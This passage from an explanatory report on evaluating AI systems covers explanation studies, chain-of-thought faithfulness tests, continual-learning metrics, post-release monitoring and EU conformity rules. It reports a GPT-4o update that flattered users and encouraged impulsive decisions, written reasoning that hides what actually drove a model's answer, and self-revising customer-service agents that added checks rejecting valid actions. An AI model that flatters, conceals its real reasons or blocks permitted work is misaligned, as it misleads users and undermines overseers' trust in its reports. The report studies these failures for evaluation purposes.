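To find out whether explanations help, an evaluator compares people who see only the system's prediction with people who also see the explanation. The evaluator also tests people and the system separately to see whether combining them is worthwhile.

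Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of such experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output than people who saw the same model as a black box, so the explanation would have passed Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified test. But it would have failed the realistic one. The people who saw the workings did not follow the model's advice more closely, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

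An experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Haufe and colleagues cite, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An evaluator should therefore measure how often people accept correct recommendations separately from how often they accept wrong ones. Ana's tutors may agree with the software more often after reading its explanations, but that is an improvement only if they still overrule its mistakes.

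The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations may help with some tasks, but a buyer has no reason to assume that a particular one will without testing it.

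### Written reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning seem to avoid these difficulties because anyone can read the steps, but the steps may not reflect what drove the answer. To test whether they do, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change and should appear in the written reasoning.

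*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned such hints more often than ordinary models, though the rate varied a lot with the type of hint. In another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 openly available models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%.

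Much of such a gap can come from the scoring. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways:

| Scoring method | Share counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Software that searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a vote by three language models on the remaining cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

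For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the search with a vote rated 97% of cases as faithful, while Claude rated 54% as faithful. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the opinion, which the search with a vote counts, but Claude judges whether the text admits the opinion's influence. A model may write that the professor favours B, say it will work the problem out itself, and then arrive at B. The choice of scorer also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search with a vote and seventh under Claude. Young does not call any of the methods correct. They measure different things, so a faithfulness rate means little without the definition of faithfulness used.

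Hint tests also detect only the influences that researchers have planted. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning contributed to its answer. They cut the text off before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model questioned the position of point A raised the share from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step in which the model also began by considering a possible mistake did not change the share.

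With 50 continuations, a share of 52% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps rather than comparing single steps. Steps that made a clear difference were fairly rare. Language models asked to identify them from the text did better than a simple baseline, but much worse than was possible given the noise in the measurements. A person reading the reasoning might well have the same trouble, though the study did not test this.

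Du and colleagues tested small Qwen models, mostly on mathematics, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models. A step that appears to contribute nothing may also have been useful, because the model can write an equivalent step after the original is removed.

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the text and checks whether the model carries them through to its answer. Whether it does depends on the difficulty of the task. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the faulty step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether steps are necessary and sufficient for the answer. It needs only ordinary access to a model, so it could cover closed systems such as GPT-5.4. An evaluator can also test the factors that the reasoning cites. If it gives missed classes as the deciding factor, changing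 the number of missed classes should change the answer.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal computation into words at each step and train a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning. This can show where the written reasoning differs from the computation, but the classifier learns from labelled examples, so it depends on someone's earlier decision about what counts as faithful.

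### The legal right to an explanation

Ana may be entitled to an explanation under two EU laws. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer, here the college, bases on the output of most high-risk systems. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The college must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure, and of the main elements of the decision.

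The other law is the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

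| What the law asks for | A test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The principles actually applied | Deletion and randomisation tests | Which replacement values to use, and how large a drop is enough |
| A concise and intelligible form | Questions to affected people who have read the explanation | What share of them has to understand it |
| The effect of different personal data | Running the system again with the data changed | Which of many possible changes to report |
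| The role of the AI system in the decision | Records of how often staff overrule it | Why they agreed with it in a particular case |

No current metric shows that either duty is met. Neither the article nor the judgment specifies a metric or a threshold. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues report finding the same gap in regulations and technical standards generally when they designed a certification scheme. They selected 95 technical methods to fill it, but note that developers built the available toolboxes largely without regard to regulation, so it is unclear how well the toolboxes suit a compliance check. The system's role in the decision also depends on how people use it, which explaining the model does not show. For example, even a perfect saliency map would not reveal that Ana's tutors approve every flag without reading her file.

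Counterfactuals come closest to being verifiable. If the college tells Ana that four fewer missed classes would have prevented the flag, anyone with access to the software can check this by changing the number and running it again. Even if the flag disappears, the explanation may be selective, because switching to the day course might also have prevented it. The explanation also describes only the software. Haufe and colleagues warn that changing an input may alter a prediction without altering the outcome it predicts, so Ana should not treat the explanation as advice on how to pass.

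Tests can therefore expose a bad explanation more easily than they can confirm a good one. Ana can't run them because she has no access to the software. If a company invokes trade secrets, the judgment requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An expert working for either could then run the tests.

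## Evaluating systems that change after release

An expert who reruns the college's software to check Ana's explanation needs the version that flagged her. If the supplier has updated the software since then, the expert is testing a different version. Every evaluation score likewise measures one version under the conditions of one period.

A released system's results can go out of date in four ways, and each affects different results.

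| What changes | Example | Results that lapse | Results that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns in use | The college's software adjusts itself after every exam | Every score that depends on what it has learned, including scores on cases it used to handle well | Scores of earlier versions, if someone stored them |
| The developer updates it | A new language model runs the refund chatbot | Tests of the model, its explanations and the whole product | Tests of untouched parts, such as the software that blocks refunds above €100 |
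| Its memory or tools grow | The chatbot keeps notes on past cases and gains access to delivery records | Task and security tests of the whole product | Tests of the bare model |
| The world shifts | More evening students pass because the exam has moved to a Saturday | Estimates for new cases | Accuracy on the old test questions |

A shift in the world is the easiest to overlook because the system's version number doesn't change. For example, when half the evening students fail, 89% of the college software's flags for them are correct. If the failure rate drops to 20% while the software's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, only 67% of those flags are correct. A shift can also take a system outside its operational design domain.

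### Measuring learning and forgetting

Avrin treats learning as a capability that cuts across all the others, so an evaluator has to measure it through changes in other scores. The usual method comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. The system learns several tasks in order, and after each one the evaluator tests it on all of them. For a weeding robot that learns to recognise three crops, the scores might be:

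| Tested after learning | Beets | Maize | Beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beets | 92% | 40% | 35% |
| Maize | 88% | 90% | 50% |
| Beans | 85% | 91% | 89% |

Backward transfer is the average change in a system's score on earlier tasks after it learns later ones. The robot's score on beets fell from 92% to 85%, a change of −7 points, while its score on maize rose from 90% to 91%. Its backward transfer over the two tasks is therefore −3 points, but the −7 is more relevant to a farmer who grows only beets.

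Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps with a task the system has not yet learned. If an untrained network scores 30% on maize and on beans, the robot had a head start of 10 points on maize and 20 on beans, so forward transfer is the average, +15 points.

Both figures need to be read alongside the average final accuracy, which is 88% here. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each rotated by a different angle. Giving each version its own tiny network produced no forgetting, but average accuracy was only 56%. A single network that learned the versions one after another reached 53%, with a backward transfer of −8 points. When it went through each version's examples five times instead of once, its accuracy fell to 43% and its backward transfer to −40 points. Their own method, which keeps some old examples and avoids updates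 that would worsen results on them, reached 86% accuracy and a backward transfer of +5 points with a single pass.

A frozen system has a backward transfer of zero, so a good backward transfer score does not show that a system learns. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) criticizes the tendency to assess continuous learning, transfer and scalability separately, and proposes a common set of metrics for them.

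### ALLIES and the price of human help

A system that learns in use may also ask people for help, and enough help would make any system look good. LNE and its partners addressed this problem in ALLIES, a European research project that began in 2017 and covered machine translation and speaker diarization (working out who speaks when in a recording).

LIUM's *ALLIES Evaluation for Autonomous Speaker Diarization Systems* describes the procedure for recordings. The system receives them in order of date. After each one, it returns its answer and a new version of itself, which processes the next. In some tasks, it may ask a simulated human expert whether the same person is speaking at two moments, or where a stretch of speech begins and ends. The expert is a program with access to the reference, so every competitor gets equally good help. Each question uses up part of the system's budget for that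 recording, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out.

Prokopalo, Meignier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Lifelong Learning Systems*, set the price of help in the same unit as the score. For an error rate, the formula is

penalised error = error after adapting + (error with the corrected part all wrong − error with the corrected part all right)

The expression in brackets is the share of the score that depends on the part a human supplied. Their example uses BLEU, a translation score based on short word sequences shared with a reference translation. Higher BLEU scores are better, so they subtract the penalty. A system translates ten sentences and scores 25.81. A human then corrects one sentence of 15 words and punctuation marks. The score would be 29.70 with that sentence right and 24.99 with it entirely wrong, so the penalty is the difference, 4.71.

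| What the system does with the correction | Score | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 25.81 | 21.10 |
| Uses it for that sentence only | 29.70 | 24.99 |
| Uses it to improve other sentences too | 32.25 | 27.54 |

Only the system that uses the human's help to improve other translations ends up above 25.81, its score without help. Prokopalo and colleagues made up those improved translations for the illustration. They also note that the penalty does not measure how long or tiring the human's work is, and that it cannot handle an answer such as "that label is wrong", which does not give the right one.

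For recordings, *Towards Lifelong Human Assisted Speaker Diarization* (Shamsi, Larcher and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler penalty, adding a fixed number of seconds to the wrongly labelled time for each question the system asked. Suppose a system mislabels 400 seconds of a one-hour programme, an error rate of 11.1%, and ten questions reduce this to 360 seconds. At 2 seconds per question, the penalised rate is 10.6%, so asking was worthwhile. At 6 seconds, it is 11.7%, which is worse than not asking.

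On French radio and television programmes, every system made fewer errors with help. But when each question carried an 8-second penalty, the penalised error rate was worse than the rate without help for all three systems. For the most accurate system, which started with an error rate of 11.0%, asking questions was worthwhile only if the penalty was no more than about 1 second per question. The limit was about 4 seconds for the least accurate, which started at 17.2%, because it had more errors for questions to remove. These figures measure correction within a single programme. The researchers left adaptation from one programme to the next for later work, so the experiment did not test lifelong learning.

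The translation task did test adaptation. Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues (2020) report in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Lifelong Learning Machine Translation* that two baseline systems gained 0.7 and 0.2 BLEU points from English to French by adapting to each document. From English to German, one gained 0.4 and the other lost 0.1. The researchers published no penalised scores. ALLIES therefore produced a well-designed method but little evidence about how well systems learn over time.

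The method also lets the user decide how much forgetting matters. Suppose a system mislabels 20% of speech in old recordings and 10% in new ones. An archive that values both equally would calculate an overall error rate of 15%, while a broadcaster that gives new recordings 80% of the weight would calculate 12%. Prokopalo and colleagues want the user to set these weights before deployment, which requires knowing whether old conditions are likely to return, as spring seedlings do each year for a weeding robot.

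### Agents that keep notes

Many current agents learn without changing the language model, by saving notes, examples or procedures and rereading them before later tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks for these memories test whether an agent can recall a fact, which does not show whether experience improves its later actions.

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts backward transfer to these agents by asking old questions again after further additions to the memory. It measures forgetting separately, as the drop from the best result so far. Suppose an agent answers a question incorrectly at first, correctly after five more tasks, and incorrectly again after ten. Its backward transfer is zero, but the forgetting measure records that it lost something it had learned.

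Researchers tested eight ways of organising memory with two language models. The best, ExpeL-MT, saves lessons from its attempts and can try a task several times. As it worked through a series of tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B did much better with ExpeL-MT than without memory, but much of this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

| Tasks | During the series, without / with memory | On new tasks, without / with memory |
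|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.6% / 80.2% | 67.5% / 67.5% |
| Choosing software functions | 64.5% / 82.0% | 67.8% / 73.3% |
| Simulated household jobs | 52.9% / 79.3% | 75.0% / 62.5% |

Extra attempts probably explain part of the gain during the series, because a second try can succeed even if the agent learned nothing from the first. The 12.5-point fall on household jobs probably amounts to only three jobs, because the scores suggest that the test had 24. Still, a developer who reported only the left-hand results would have greatly overstated what the agent learned. Forgetting generally increased as the memory covered more tasks. ExpeL-MT used 7.4 times as many tokens as the model without memory, and another method used 36 times as many.

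Agents can also rewrite their own procedures. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) let customer-service agents revise their workflow after failures on hard airline, retail and telecom cases. The agents kept adding checks, which sometimes rejected valid actions or ended a case that could still have succeeded. After the updates, they solved 41.8% of simple cases and 23.9% of hard ones. Agents told to preserve the essentials of the original workflow solved 52.8% and 33.4%. The 11-point gap on simple cases is the difference between two ways of updating. Measuring how much either agent forgot would require its score before the updates.

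The largest of these tests, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments in one professional role, with later assignments drawing on earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one submission each. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.7%, and the cost rose from $411 to $721.

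That system passed the first level of 86% of the ladders and completed 23% of them. The decline does not prove that the system learned poorly, because an agent with a constant 86% chance of passing each level would complete only 47% of the ladders, and the later levels have more requirements. To isolate the effect of learning, the evaluator would have to run the same agent with its memory wiped before each task and compare the results. The benchmark's developers describe this comparison but did not make it.

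The automatic grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria, but the pass rates are less certain than that figure suggests, because a level has 27 criteria on average and the agent must meet all of them. If the grader's errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one criterion in more than half the levels. Errors probably cluster, though, and many would not change the verdict.

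A single trial also does not show whether an agent consistently applies what it has learned. For example, an agent that has learned to check a customer's order number may do so in only four of six trials. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that earlier studies of agents that learn from experience report success on one trial and do not measure reliability over repeated trials.

### Monitoring after release

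Monitoring shows when the release test results no longer describe the system. The log should record what someone would need to reconstruct a case later: the model version, its instructions, the tools and memory it had, the input, the output, what staff did with the output, and the outcome once it is known. If privacy rules forbid storing the input, the log may have to hold a summary instead. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. If the college's software flags students in October and they sit the exam in June, a log kept for only six months will be deleted before anyone can compare the flags with the results.

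When outcomes are known quickly, a control chart is enough. Suppose staff check 200 refund decisions a week and the chatbot normally gets 4% wrong, or eight. The count varies by chance, so the operator sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which means 17 errors or more. False alarms will occur about once in six years. If the true error rate doubles to 8%, the alarm has a 43% chance of sounding in any one week and about a 90% chance within four weeks. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

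When outcomes arrive late, the operator can watch the inputs and outputs instead. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the mix of cases at release with the mix now:

index = sum over all groups of (share now − share at release) × ln(share now / share at release)

If evening students rise from 50% to 70% of the college's intake, the index is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 warrants investigation and one above 0.25 counts as a large shift. The index can mislead. It may rise even though the software handles the new mix well, or stay at zero because the mix is unchanged, even though the course has become harder and students with the same records now fail more often.

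Some outcomes can't be observed because people act on the system's output. If a flagged student repeats an introductory class and then passes, nobody can tell whether the flag was wrong or the class worked. To find out, the college could keep a few randomly chosen flagged students in the normal course. This is defensible if the class is burdensome and may not help, but much less so in a hospital, where a flag may indicate a life-threatening infection. Hospital experts can instead review a random sample of cases, including some the software did not flag, because patients it missed would not appear among the alerts.

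The operator should decide before release what will trigger a new test:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model or changed instructions | The whole task, plus every past failure that someone has fixed |
| New tool, permission or kind of memory | The task with the addition, and attempts to misuse it |
| An alarm from the error rate or the mix of cases | A fresh sample of recent cases with new references |
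| A serious incident | The incident itself, recreated, and similar cases |
| A fixed period without any of these | A small standard test, in case a supplier has changed something unannounced |

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a missing local check is a tool for estimating patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool came from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

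| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

At the alert level the researchers examined, the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not promptly received antibiotics. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

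This gap shows that a hospital could not rely on the supplier's figure, and that it could have found this out by checking the model against its own records before the alerts reached the wards. The gap does not prove that the model got worse after release, because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic and studied different patients.

A second study, covering 24 hospitals, found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% around the first Covid-19 admissions, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. The additional alerts were not necessarily errors, because the remaining patients were sicker, but any hospital charting its alert rate would have seen within days that it needed to check its earlier results. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

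### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike the hospitals in the sepsis case, which lacked a test, OpenAI had many tests when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It still released a version that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

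OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before release, results looked good both in tests on standard datasets and in a trial that gave the new version to a small group of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and the company went ahead because trial users liked the model. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous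 version, which took about 24 hours.

People tend to like agreeable answers, so a trial that measures approval counts flattery as an improvement. Including more users would only have made that wrong result more precise. The training had the same weakness because it also rewarded approval. This failure of validity is particularly awkward because OpenAI had already defined the property it failed to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

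OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also concluded that it should not treat any launch as small. For an evaluator, this means testing the combined update, because tests of its individual parts had missed the problem.

### Approving changes in advance

If every change required a new approval, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known faults in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices, under a law of December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. The agency's guidance on AI software asks for three parts:

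- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for someone to test them
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it for each hospital. The protocol could require testing each new version on 2,000 recent hospital stays that were not used to develop it. The version would have to detect at least 80% of sepsis cases and give no more than four false alerts for each correct one, or it could not be used. Adding heart attack prediction would change the device's purpose, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

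If the protocol lets each update score one point below the previous version, ten updates can lower the score by ten points, so it should also compare every version with the original. It should also limit repeated attempts, because if a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, though these duties do not apply yet. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The college's supplier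 could thus plan to retrain its software every summer within stated error rates. If the college started using the software to select applicants, that would change its purpose. A customer that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's duties.

The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, tutors might write "at risk" in the file of every flagged student, and next year's version might be trained on those files. The note would predict flags very well, so the system's predictions would become more confident without any new information about students. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back in this way. One remedy is to exclude from the training data anything that staff wrote after seeing a flag.

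After sale, the provider must follow a monitoring plan, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Deployers must monitor the system in use and report risks to the provider. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two for the most serious disruptions. The Act lets the provider choose how to measure drift and what level triggers an alarm, so two providers of similar software could both comply even if one detects a fault months before the other.

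### Freezing or permitting change

Freezing a system means its test results still apply to the version people use. An auditor can rerun the exact version that made a decision, and the system cannot forget what it has learned or be trained on its own mistakes. But the conditions in which the system is used can still change. The sepsis alerts multiplied in 2020 because the patients changed, and a frozen model would have kept issuing them. Freezing also leaves every known fault in place, including security holes.

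Bounded change addresses those problems only to the extent that its tests cover what matters. OpenAI's update passed the checks that could have blocked it, so a regulator who had approved changes in advance on the basis of the same checks would also have allowed the flattery. An advance-approval plan needs a way to stop an update for reasons nobody listed in advance, and a stored earlier version to restore.

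A system that makes decisions with serious consequences should usually collect data in use but learn from it only offline. The developer then tests the result as a new version and releases it to a few users first. This delays improvements, and the delay may do harm when conditions change quickly, so the operator also needs permission to switch the system off. Continuous learning is easier to justify where errors do little harm, outcomes are known within days and someone can undo the change, as with a translation tool that picks up a newspaper's preferred spellings. The same distinction applies to an agent's memory. A note that a customer prefers French can take effect at once, but a note that changes when the agent pays refunds should go through the release tests.

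## Checking conformity with law and standards

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a supplier shows that its software performs well enough to meet the law. A supplier that retests its software after every change still has to show this. An assessor can only check precisely stated requirements, and the EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail for others to specify.

### Following accuracy through the AI Act

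The college's software is a high-risk system under the Act because it helps decide what level of teaching a student receives. Its accuracy has to pass through five steps:

| Step | What it involves | The college's software |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" | No number |
| Standard | A harmonised standard can specify how to measure accuracy | Still a draft |
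| Test criterion | The provider fixes metrics and thresholds before testing | Find at least 75% of failing students in each group |
| Evidence | Signed test reports in the technical documentation | 80% found in each group last year |
| Declaration | The provider states that the system meets the Act | A signed document, a CE marking and an entry in an EU database |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but does not specify any. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, with the help of metrology bodies, but it does not set thresholds either, so providers currently choose their own.

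The Act does not settle whether the supplier should compare plain percentages with the 75% criterion or require the whole range within the 95% margin of error to lie above it. The software meets the criterion on plain percentages, with 80% for both groups. Of the evening students, 500 failed, so the margin is 3.5 percentage points and the range starts at 76.5%, which is still above the criterion. Only 200 day students failed, which widens the margin to 5.5 points. Their range starts at 74.5%, so the software misses the criterion for day students if the whole range has to lie above 75%.

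The supplier could avoid the difficulty by choosing 70% instead, so its reason for the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. One defensible reason would be that tutors working without the software find 65% of the students who later fail. Robustness needs its own criterion. For example, the supplier could delete a random week of attendance records from every file and require that no more than 2% of the flags change.

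The declaration does not have to include any of these figures. The reasoning behind the threshold goes into the technical documentation, which the college normally does not see. A national authority can demand that documentation after the software is on sale and conclude that 75% was too low. If the supplier appeals, a court would decide whether the threshold was adequate.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

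The college's supplier carries out the whole assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine the result before the first sale. Under this procedure, called internal control, the supplier verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it developed and monitors the software as documented.

Other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law.

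| System | Who assesses it | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software for education, hiring or credit checks | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis alarm sold as a medical device | A notified body, under the procedure for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
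| Weeding robot with AI as a safety component | Whoever the EU's machinery law requires | AI requirements due in that law by 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for software like the college's were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities.

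The amendment also clarifies that a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release software in November 2027 and then leave it unchanged, even if an update would make it more accurate.

Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess their AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI rules for those products apply. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act, and a shortage of designated bodies could delay new devices.

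According to BSI (2026), a British certification company, the assessment of AI in such products covers the quality management system, the technical documentation, and the models and datasets. Under the Act's procedure, a notified body that finds the provider's tests unconvincing can run further tests. It may examine the trained model only if other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. Outside experts therefore often review the provider's evidence without repeating the measurements.

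### How a standard acquires legal force

A company can follow any standard, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Under this presumption, an authority must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

The Commission first sends a request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Interested parties can comment during a public enquiry, and national standards bodies vote. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards.

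The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one that August. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

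EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be completed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a harmonised standard in July, but a company that followed it that summer did not yet benefit from the presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for matters such as testing, documentation and change control. The college's supplier could use the standard to show that its procedure for setting accuracy thresholds is sound, but not that 75% is enough.

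The other standards were still in development in October. They include these drafts:

| Draft | Subject | Question it bears on for the college |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | How much remaining risk to students is acceptable? |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Which differences between evening and day students need correcting? |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness: logging, transparency and human oversight | Can a tutor understand and overrule a flag? |
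| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness: accuracy and robustness | How should the supplier measure the 80%? |

None of these standards can support a presumption of conformity yet, and their wording may change. In its reply to an inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission listed criteria for its review, including that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. But a standard for every sector can hardly set one error rate for both exam software and border control, and more time will not change that. If it leaves the rate to the provider, the most important choice remains open. A dozen officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

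### Who writes the standards

The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying. The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the bodies that write AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Bram Vranken, a researcher there, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was deeply problematic because standards were being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights and bias.

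The Commission replied that industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It also cited a JTC 21 questionnaire, according to which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence about who influences the standards, because the Commission has no official statistics and the membership list does not show who employs each expert. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wants consultants to name their clients.

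Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They advise on the law but do not draft or vote. Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses also have representatives there, and the EU helps to fund them. These groups still struggle to keep up, partly because the work takes years and participation is expensive.

The public cannot follow the discussions, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's agendas and minutes. The Commission argues that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, and that disclosing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU Court of Justice had ruled only on finished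 standards. The court had left open whether the public interest also justifies disclosing the papers behind them.

On 27 November, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her recommendations do not bind the Commission. Transparency matters to evaluators because anyone who wants to challenge a metric in a standard needs to know which alternatives the committee rejected and why.

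### Products, processes and management systems

Companies can also obtain certificates that the law does not require. Similar-sounding certificates can cover different things, so a buyer has to find out what the certifier examined.

| What the certificate covers | Example | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A certificate for one version of a sepsis alarm | That the alarm works equally well in a hospital with different patients |
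| A development process | LNE's process certificate for AI | That any particular system is accurate |
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | That the company's products are accurate or comply with the AI Act |

LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* describes audits of how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains machine-learning software. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years. The auditors examine the company's evaluation process, including its test protocols and metrics, so they could discover that the college's supplier had chosen its 75% threshold only after seeing the results. But LNE's standard sets no requirements for the AI function itself, so a supplier whose software misses half the failing students could keep its certificate.

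Even LNE's marketing blurs the difference between certifying a process and certifying a product. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* presents the process certificate as "reliably demonstrating the levels of performance, robustness, ethics and explainability" of AI products. In a testimonial on LNE's site, a manager at the road builder Colas writes that certifying "our Infracare solution" reassured potential customers, who could easily believe that LNE had approved the product.

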